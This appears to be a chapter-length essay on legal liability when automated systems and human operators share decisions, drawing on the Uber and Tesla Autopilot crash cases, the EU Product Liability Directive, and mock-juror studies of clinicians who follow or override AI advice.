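The duty to supervise is also limited by what the person can see, how much time they have to act and whether they have the power to intervene, and a deployer cannot remove those limits by writing "must supervise at all times" into a job description. People are bad at watching a system that almost never fails, so an organisation that relies on them to do it has to check that they can. Two road deaths show how differently the law can treat a driver who was not watching.

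### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel.

The Herzberg crash involved design failures rather than a malfunction. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her tracked path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. They had also programmed it to delay hard braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself.

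Vasquez spent about a third of the drive looking down and looked up about a second before the impact. Police concluded that a television show was playing on Vasquez's phone. Vasquez's lawyers said their client was only listening to the show and had been reading company messages on a work phone. If that was true, Uber's working practices may have contributed to the distraction.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had recently reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

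Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019, a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The case for a finding of operator error is good, since a competent safety driver would have been watching the road. But the only person convicted had the least influence over the design, which largely fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. The civil claim ended in a private settlement and the criminal case in a plea, so no court decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

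### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury did have to decide. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's automatic steering and speed control, switched on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

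The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) lists the facts both sides accepted. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not activate its emergency braking. About 66 seconds before the crash, it had displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking.

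The evidence against McGee was strong. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also knew that responding to stop signs was his job.

But Tesla had reason to know that McGee was misusing the system. In three months, the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. McGee often responded by stopping, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. The owner's manual reserved automatic steering for highways and limited-access roads, but the car also allowed it on the road McGee was using.

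McGee believed that Autopilot and the emergency brakes had malfunctioned. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* explains that this left the claims of defective design and failure to warn. The jury could therefore find against Tesla without finding that anything in the car was broken. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* lists the alleged design defects: drivers could restart Autopilot right after a lockout, they could use it on unsuitable roads, and it did not warn or brake when it detected obstacles.

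Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame. Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reports that Bloom replied that McGee's admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. That expectation is characteristic of a coordination breakdown. It may also have mattered that the victims had never chosen to rely on Autopilot. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes this as the first such case with a third-party victim.

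### The missing crash data

The car's record of the crash was missing for years. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers just after the impact and marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably deleted the server copy as well. When a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, a technician told him the data was corrupted. In 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs copied the Autopilot computer's memory and found the snapshot within minutes. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

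Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of recovering it. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and said the data helped its case, because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs thought the data showed that the car should have warned McGee.

Both readings are plausible. In the video that the hacker made from the data, the car detects a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph the car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds, so an alarm would have given a man reaching for his phone very little time to react. Automatic braking could have done more. A car braking hard on a dry road, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, needs about 158 feet to stop from 62 mph, so braking from 170 feet could have stopped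 it just in time. If braking had begun only at 116 feet, the car would still have been doing about 32 mph when it hit the Chevrolet. These figures assume that the brakes act instantly, and they do not show that the system should have recognised an emergency so early. One of the plaintiffs' own experts never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on.

### The shares and the appeal

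In August 2025, the jury assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, or $42.6 million in total. The jury must therefore have valued the whole loss at about $129 million.

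| | Share of fault | Share of the compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | About $86.5 million | None |
| Tesla | 33% | $42.6 million | $200 million |

Tesla bore the smaller share of the fault but owes far more, about $243 million, because of the punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Bloom had refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), Tesla claims that a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the cap is based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

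A federal appeals court has yet to rule on the case. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the award or at least apply a three-to-one cap, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. A Florida Senate bill to limit manufacturers' liability for such systems had stalled in committee that March.

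The drivers in Tempe and Key Largo made much the same mistake, and both companies had built systems that kept operating while the driver looked away. If anything, Uber had more control, since it employed its driver and set the working conditions, while McGee was a customer. The outcomes differed largely because Benavides Leon's family and Angulo turned down a settlement and took the manufacturer to trial.

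### Europe's new product liability rules

In Florida, Tesla's share of the fault limited the compensation it owed. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the manufacturer of a defective product owes an injured person full compensation even if somebody else's carelessness contributed to the harm. If a defective pump and a careless nurse together harm a patient, the patient can claim the whole loss from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of the money from the nurse under national law. Only the fault of the injured person, or of somebody for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a driver hurt in a crash like McGee's might recover less, or nothing.

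The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, which left products first sold on that day under neither the new rules nor the old ones, and a correction in May 2026 closed the gap. A pump sold in 2025 stays under the old rules, which date from 1985, even if it harms somebody in 2030. However, a substantially modified product counts as new, and a software update can be a substantial modification.

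Software is now expressly a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Non-commercial free and open-source software is exempt. The Directive's explanatory recitals also extend liability to some suppliers of data. A continuous service that a product depends on, such as traffic data for a navigation system, counts as a component when it is within the manufacturer's control.

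A hospital that only uses a program it has bought is not liable under the Directive. It may become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the program or writes its own. Repairers who make no substantial modification are also exempt, though national negligence law still applies to them and to the hospital.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. This covers both malfunctions and design failures, so the injured person doesn't have to know which one occurred. Manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration, and cannot make an unsafe product safe by adding warnings to the manual. They also answer for a safety device that fails to prevent the harm it was made to prevent. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a pump's blockage alarm is much the same.

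The Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It excludes purely financial loss and damage to property used only for work. A claimant whose benefits a faulty program had stopped could not use it to claim the missing money. Subpostmasters made to repay shortfalls that never existed could not use it to recover their payments, and the dairy whose sensor led an operator to ruin the milk could not use it to claim for the loss. Much of the automation in public services therefore falls outside the Directive.

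### How the finding shifts the burden of proof

Normally the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. To make this easier, the Directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has once a claim is plausible, in an understandable form and with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The text does not require the failure to be deliberate, so a European claimant in the position of the Benavides family might have benefited from the presumption without proving that Tesla hid anything. A court must also presume a defect if the product lacks logging equipment that the law requires.

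It must do the same if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A pump that delivers twice the dose shown on its display would probably qualify, and the patient would not have to find the corrupted file that caused the error. The manufacturer can still try to rebut the presumption, but any remaining doubt now counts against the manufacturer.

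Florida has a similar rule, dating from 1981, that lets a jury infer a defect when a product malfunctions in normal use. In 2017 a modified Ford Mustang exploded and severely burned its owner, and experts never established why. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that an appeals court considered the rule in July 2026 and upheld a $103 million award against Ford.

None of this helps a claimant if the finding is genuine disagreement, because there is then no malfunction from which to presume a defect.

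| Finding | What the injured person has to prove | Who loses if doubt remains about the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious malfunction | That it caused the harm during foreseeable use | Manufacturer |
| Possible fault in a very complex system | That a defect is likely and full proof excessively difficult | Manufacturer |
| Genuine disagreement | The defect, the damage and the link between them | Injured person |

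The middle row matters most for systems that learn from examples. Even a sound model will miss some tumours, so a single miss is not an obvious malfunction. But if the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that one is likely.

The investigators began with a 30 per cent chance of malfunction, 20 per cent of design failure and 10 per cent of coordination breakdown. If a misleading display would explain the coordination breakdown, all three would make the product defective, so the chance of a defect is 60 per cent. A court that normally requires 90 per cent would reject the claim. But it will presume a defect if it accepts that full proof is excessively difficult and takes "likely", which the Directive does not define, to mean more than 50 per cent. If a replay then rules out a malfunction, the chance of a defect falls to 30 out of the remaining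 70, or 43 per cent, and the presumption no longer applies. A manufacturer with a sound product therefore has good reason to keep the records that make a replay possible.

### Which countries are ready

All 27 member states have to put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished by the summer. Twelve other countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

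Germany caught up in October, when the Bundestag passed its law (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The new rules will cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive binds governments, so nobody can sue a private company directly under one that the country has not yet adopted. Until Austria adopts this one, its courts will have to interpret existing law to match the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

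National laws will also differ a little. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which might make the presumption easier to obtain. The Directive lets manufacturers escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time. Countries can remove that defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it.

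### California and Britain

California has addressed the narrower question of whether a defendant can blame the AI itself. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it autonomously caused the alleged harm.

The law creates no new liability. A claimant still has to prove negligence or a defect, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another person shares the fault. A hospital could argue that the developer of its triage program hid a known weakness, but not that nobody is responsible because the program acted on its own. The law also gives operators no special protection, so a doctor who used the program cannot use its autonomy as a defense either, but can argue that the developer shares the fault.

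Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user in charge" for a person who sits where they could take control while an authorised car drives itself. That person commits no offence through the way the car drives. A company named when the car is authorised answers to the regulator for how the car drives. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates victims first and can then pursue whoever was at fault.

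The user in charge must respond when the car asks them to take over, and their immunity for the driving ends when the time allowed for that runs out. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance. In 2025, the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for putting the full Act into effect, so no private driver has the immunity yet.

The Act would not have helped Vasquez or McGee. It counts a car as driving itself only if nobody has to watch it in order to step in at once, and both drivers had to watch. This is a sensible standard because it removes the duty to monitor entirely instead of leaving people responsible for a task they do badly. But manufacturers may keep selling systems that fall just short of it, where the driver still has to watch and takes the blame.

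### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing paid heavily for the two 737 MAX crashes, but hardly any individual was penalized. In January 2021, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US regulator about MCAS. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion to defer its prosecution for conspiracy to defraud the United States. That sum comprised about $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

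In 2024, after a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, the Department of Justice decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to improve its compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then stopped seeking a conviction and settled for a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The judge criticised the settlement but dismissed the case in November 2025, and some of the families challenged the dismissal.

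In the civil cases over the Ethiopian crash, Boeing accepted liability in a 2021 agreement, and the families who signed it gave up their claims to punitive damages. Juries therefore had to decide only how much compensation Boeing owed for each death. The first jury to do so, in November 2025, awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a passenger.

The only person to stand trial was Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot, whom prosecutors accused of misleading the regulator. Forkner's lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job and later paid $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors, without admitting it. Many people made decisions about MCAS, which makes it much harder to prove that any one of them committed a crime than to prove a case against a safety driver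 alone in a car.

### Does strict liability make people careless or timid?

Strict liability makes manufacturers pay for defects even if they were not careless. Critics object that operators will be less careful when someone else pays, and that developers will hold back useful products.

There is good evidence, in at least one setting, that people take less care when the manufacturer is liable for accidents. Since 1994, American law has shielded manufacturers of small aircraft from most claims once an aircraft is 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), found that aircraft became less likely to crash after passing that age. Pilots and owners also behaved more cautiously, apparently because they could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer.

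But those pilots risked their own lives and aircraft, and they or their families would have received the money. A nurse gets nothing when a manufacturer compensates a patient, and still has to answer to the hospital and the professional regulator. The objection is therefore stronger for drivers and private pilots than for nurses and caseworkers. The Directive partly addresses this objection by letting courts reduce the compensation of injured people who were at fault.

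The evidence on how liability affects developers is mixed. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that higher liability costs were associated with more innovation in American industries up to a point, but with less where the costs were very high. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that new patents for medical implants fell substantially after companies that supplied plastics for implants were sued, though patents for the plastics themselves did not fall significantly. None of this research concerns AI, but it suggests that liability discourages innovation most when it falls on a supplier with little to gain from the finished product. The Directive makes some allowance for this by letting a manufacturer agree not to recover compensation costs from a small software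 company whose code it uses.

Too little liability is also harmful, because it can lead manufacturers to leave faults that are worth correcting. Suppose a fault will cause €1 million of harm in one pump out of 2,000, and correcting it costs €200 a pump. The expected harm is €500 a pump, so the correction is worth making. A manufacturer that has to pay for all the harm will correct the fault, but one that pays only 33 per cent, because juries assign the rest to nurses, expects to pay €165 a pump and saves money by leaving the fault in place.

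Punitive damages can restore the incentive, but they are hard to predict. The three attorneys general told the appeals court in the Tesla case that excessive punitive awards discourage useful innovation. Their argument has some force against a $200 million award on top of $42.6 million in compensation, but much less against making a manufacturer pay in full for the harm its product did.

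## Who answers when the disagreement was genuine

Product liability requires a defect, and in a genuine disagreement there is none. The system worked as intended and the clinician judged competently, but a patient may still have died. The family will usually seek redress from the clinician, who made the final choice.

Suppose again that a patient has an 8 per cent chance of a clot. The program recommends treatment and the clinician would rather wait, because they weigh the two possible harms differently. The clinician can follow the program or override it, and either choice can turn out well or badly.

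| What the clinician did | What happened to the patient | How it tends to look afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the program and treated | Recovered | Routine care |
| Followed the program and treated | Had no clot, and bled badly from the drug | The clinician let a computer decide |
| Overrode the program and waited | Recovered | Good clinical instinct |
| Overrode the program and waited | Had a clot, and died of it | The clinician ignored a correct warning |

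A fair judgement depends on what the clinician knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. The two overrides in the table therefore deserve the same verdict, and so do the two decisions to treat. A hospital would be punishing bad luck if it disciplined the clinician over the eight patients in 100 who turned out to have a clot but praised the same decision in the other 92.

One valid objection is that outcomes are evidence about decisions. Suppose that one override in ten is careless, and that 30 per cent of careless overrides and 8 per cent of sound ones end badly. Of 1,000 overrides, 30 careless and 72 sound ones will end badly. A bad outcome therefore raises the chance that an override was careless from 10 per cent to about 29 per cent. That is a good reason to open a review, but most of the clinicians reviewed will have acted soundly.

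The injured patient's claim to redress is harder to settle. The patient did not choose the program or its threshold, and may not know there was a conflict. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Model Documentation in Translational Science* (Brereton, Malik and colleagues, 2023) notes that patients often never learn whether the final decision followed an AI recommendation or went against it. If the clinician was not negligent and the product was not defective, most legal systems leave the patient to bear the loss.

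Courts could help such patients by stretching the idea of negligence until somebody with insurance has to pay, but that would mean finding competent clinicians at fault. It would be better to separate compensation from fault, as New Zealand does for many injuries from medical treatment. If two in every 1,000 sound decisions end in a harm worth £100,000, paying for all of them costs £200 per decision. A hospital can budget for that, which would spare families a £100,000 loss they couldn't plan for.

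Such a scheme still has to decide whether the choice caused the harm, which is often impossible to know for a single patient. Paying whenever the outcome is bad would avoid that question but turn the scheme into general insurance against illness.

### The standard of care

A professional is negligent when their care falls below what the law expects of a competent colleague. American courts traditionally judged physicians by what other physicians customarily do, and some now ask what a reasonable physician would do. English courts have held since *Bolam* in 1957 that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would support the decision, and later added that this support must have a logical basis. Under any of these tests, a genuine disagreement should rarely amount to negligence, since competent peers could have taken the same position. But a court does not have to accept an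 investigator's finding, and will hear its own experts.

Following a program's advice is not a defence in itself. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026), most legal experts still consider the human professional responsible for the final decision when a program only assists. A doctor who carelessly accepts a flawed recommendation is responsible in the same way as one who misreads a blood test.

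Doctors who consult a program might hope for the protection the law gives juniors who consult a senior. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery and asked a registrar to check it. The registrar missed the mistake. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that the junior had met the duty of care by asking, and that the registrar had been negligent. The House of Lords later ordered a retrial on whether the mistake had caused the baby's blindness. The comparison is imperfect because responsibility passed from the junior to the registrar, so the family still had somebody to sue. If a doctor could escape liability by consulting a program that was wrong but not defective, nobody would be liable in the doctor's place.

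*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, explains that clinicians may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, and for disregarding available information if they override a correct one. Using AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent, so courts have little custom to guide them.

Decided cases offer little guidance. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) justifies its use of experiments on the grounds that there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI. However, Sokol reports in a September 2026 opinion article, cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

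### When the system is usually right

The standard will probably move as programs improve. Suppose a scan has two possible readings, a doctor is right 85 per cent of the time, and the doctor's mistakes are independent of the program's. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the program is right 95 per cent of the time, then

chance that the program is right and the doctor wrong = 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425

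chance that the doctor is right and the program wrong = 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425

chance that the program is right, given a disagreement = 0.1425 / (0.1425 + 0.0425) ≈ 77%

| How often the program is right overall | How often it is right when the two disagree |
|---|---|
| 85% | 50% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

If a program is right 99 per cent of the time, a doctor who overrides it merely because the scan looks different to them will be wrong 19 times out of 20, which would be hard to call competent. *Ethical and Legal Challenges* describes an emerging argument that physicians could become negligent by ignoring such tools, and a worry that this will pressure them to defer to the tools against their own judgement.

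But the table gives averages, and a doctor may have information about the patient that the program lacks. A radiologist who has seen the same shadow on a scan from five years ago has a good reason to dismiss a flag, however accurate the program is in general. As programs improve, courts should therefore still allow overrides but expect a more specific reason for them.

Improving accuracy also doesn't settle a conflict about values. In the clot example, the clinician and the program both put the risk at 8 per cent. If a better program put it at 8.2 per cent, they would still disagree about whether to treat.

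### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how the American public would judge such doctors. In March 2020, a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 adults each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A program recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The physician follows the advice or gives the other dose, and in every version the treatment harms the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

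Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with American and German adults, and in 2023 and 2024 with German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

| Who gave the ratings | Followed advice, standard dose | Followed advice, unusual dose | Rejected advice, standard dose | Rejected advice, unusual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
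| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German physicians' second rating as 60.07, on a scale that ends at 7.)

Tobia and colleagues emphasise that physicians who receive standard advice do 1.9 points better if they accept it. But physicians who reject that advice also give five times as much of the drug, so the comparison changes two things at once. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the advice. In 2020, following the program added 1.22 points for both the standard dose (5.77 − 4.55) and the unusual one (5.09 − 3.87), while giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one added only 0.68. So the participants cared more about whether the physician had followed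 the program than about whether the treatment was normal.

By 2023 the American pattern was the same but much weaker, with following the program worth 0.42 points. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the difference may come from the samples and the wording. The 2020 study excluded about a third of its participants for failing attention or comprehension checks, and the 2023 study excluded nearly half of its American participants. Tobia and colleagues got similar results when they added the excluded participants back in.

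The German physicians judged most leniently, and rated it equally reasonable to follow the program for either dose. But they came from only four academic hospitals, and because the 248 physicians were spread over four stories, small differences between their ratings mean little.

Legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would scare doctors away from unusual AI advice. These results suggest otherwise, at least for advice that a hospital's approved system routinely gives. They also cover only half of the four possible outcomes, since the patient came to harm in every story. A doctor's real risk depends on how likely harm is in the first place. Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of harm if the doctor follows the program and 5 per cent if the doctor overrides it, and that after a harm a jury would find against 40 per cent of doctors who followed and 60 per cent of those who overrode:

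risk of liability when following = 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%

risk of liability when overriding = 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%

Even a doctor who cared only about avoiding lawsuits should override the system here. Jurors prefer doctors who follow it, so overriding adds some lawsuits, but making the better medical decision prevents more.

### Radiologists who miss what the program found

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a more common kind of conflict, in which a program flags an abnormality and the radiologist sees none. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a radiologist who missed a stroke patient's brain bleed and one over a radiologist who missed a chest abnormality in a patient who later died. The researchers randomly varied whether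 the case description mentioned an AI system, whether the system had found the abnormality, and whether the jurors learned the system's error rate.

| Brain-bleed case | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI in the story | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its "all clear" is wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

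The program's disagreement hurt the radiologist about three times as much as its agreement helped. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" and suspects that people assume AI is always right. According to Brown University, jurors who learned that AI makes mistakes were more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it.

Evidence in such a trial should include error rates, because a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a program reads 1,000 brain scans, of which 50 show a bleed. It finds 45 of the 50 and also flags 45 healthy scans. It is right about 950 scans, so its maker can truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate. But half of its 90 flags are false alarms. A juror who hears only the accuracy figure may think the radiologist dismissed a near-certain bleed, when the flag had only an even chance of being right.

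In the brain-bleed case, the rate that most clearly helped radiologists was the share of the program's negative results that are wrong. In the invented example, that is 5 out of 910, or about 0.5 per cent. Jurors may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable program must have been hard to see. That reasoning makes sense only if the scans that programs get wrong are also hard for people to read, and often they aren't.

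Jurors also know about the abnormality when they judge the radiologist who missed it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, it is hard to convince them to excuse the person who missed it. In hospitals that store the AI program's marks with the image, as *Radiologist burnout* (2026) describes, a flag permanently points out the abnormality.

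A later experiment from the same group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied how the radiologist had worked. All 282 participants read that the program had correctly flagged a brain bleed and that the radiologist had dismissed it. 74.7 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the program's result already visible, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had read it first without the program and then again with it. The sample is small, so the true difference could be from about 11 to 33 percentage points, but even an 11-point difference would matter in court.

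The second figure is close to the 56 per cent of jurors who sided with the patient when the earlier story involved no AI. Reading the scan twice seems to remove most of the penalty, even though the radiologist reaches the same wrong answer. The jurors had some reason for this, because a radiologist who commits to an opinion before seeing the program's has clearly exercised independent judgement.

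Participants in all of these experiments read short summaries and gave their opinions alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with each other for hours. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of verdicts. But most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury, and lawyers negotiating a settlement will care about the direction of the effect.

Radiologists seem to give very little weight to flags that conflict with their own reading. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), 33 of 65 radiologists agreed that they trusted their program when it supported their reading, but only two agreed that they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. They had some reason for this distrust, since only 12 thought the program's false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. A jury that knows only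 that the flag was correct will find the distrust hard to understand.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, argue that doctors may come to absorb the legal consequences of AI advice, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. They build on Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone and explain in more detail how the law would produce one.

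In the usual arrangement, a program makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts or replaces it. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer this arrangement, because getting approval is quicker and cheaper for a product that supports clinicians than for one that makes the diagnosis. NHS guidance in England also requires a professional to make the final decision, and warns that the professional may be legally accountable for it. Yet a doctor who sees a recommendation to start insulin may not know that the program is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

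When a patient is harmed, the clinician is the easiest person to sue. To sue the software company in England, the patient must find a defect in a system that few people understand, and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software without hardware. A claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the employer has to pay if it succeeds. The clinician can ask the company to contribute, but must prove that the company was also liable, and the company's contract may exclude such claims.

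The employer's payment does not fully protect the clinician, because the court must first find that the clinician was negligent. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians often blame themselves after an accident anyway, sometimes with serious effects on their mental health, and will learn little from one if nobody can explain the program's advice. They predict that many will simply switch the program off. (Tom Lawton's declaration of interests lists being "a potential liability sink".)

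The argument is most persuasive when the program was wrong and the clinician could not have known. A clinician who genuinely disagreed with the program had a competent reason for the decision, and so had more control than a liability sink has. If courts applied the standard of care correctly, that clinician would not be liable. The mock-juror experiments give some reason to fear that courts won't always do so.

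Lawton and colleagues discuss several remedies. One, taken from the legal scholars Smith and Fotheringham, is an insurance scheme that clinicians and software companies would both pay into. It would suit genuine disagreements well if it paid out without a finding of fault, but it is only a proposal. Extending product liability to software, as the European Union has done, would help only patients injured by a defect.

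Their other remedy is to have the program predict the patient's blood sugar and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, instead of recommending insulin, and leave the choice to the clinician and patient. This would remove conflicts about how to weigh the same risks, because the program would no longer weigh them. It would not help when the clinician thinks the predictions are wrong.

### The case for a final human decision

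Lawton and colleagues prefer two designs, both of which still leave the final decision to the clinician. They object to responsibility without understanding or control, and expect clinicians to accept liability more readily for decisions they can really make. Their disagreement with defenders of human control is therefore narrower than the phrase "liability sink" suggests.

Those defenders have a good argument too. A person who must answer for a decision has a reason to check it and can consider what the patient wants. The call workers in Allegheny County caught many of their program's wrong scores partly because they had listened to the callers. Holding the clinician responsible also gives the patient someone to question and, if necessary, sue.

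Patients and doctors mostly share this view. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, interviewed 11 heart doctors and 20 patients in the Netherlands about a program for ruling out disease of the heart's arteries. Ten doctors and 11 patients thought the doctor should remain fully responsible. One patient said this would keep doctors alert, so that they didn't just read a note and consider the job done. Four patients preferred to divide responsibility, with the developer answering for the program's output and the doctor for deciding how to use it.

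Five doctors and nine patients said the program should be used only if a professional checks its output and can overrule it. Only two doctors and three patients said that a doctor should be free to overrule it on intuition. They had a point, because an experienced doctor may notice that a patient looks ill before being able to say why. But a doctor would find it difficult to defend that intuition to a jury that knows the program was right.

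The interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, and none of the interviewees had used the program in practice. Other doctors are less willing to take responsibility alone. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41 per cent expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 42 American psychiatrists and family doctors, who counted legal liability among the risks of using AI.

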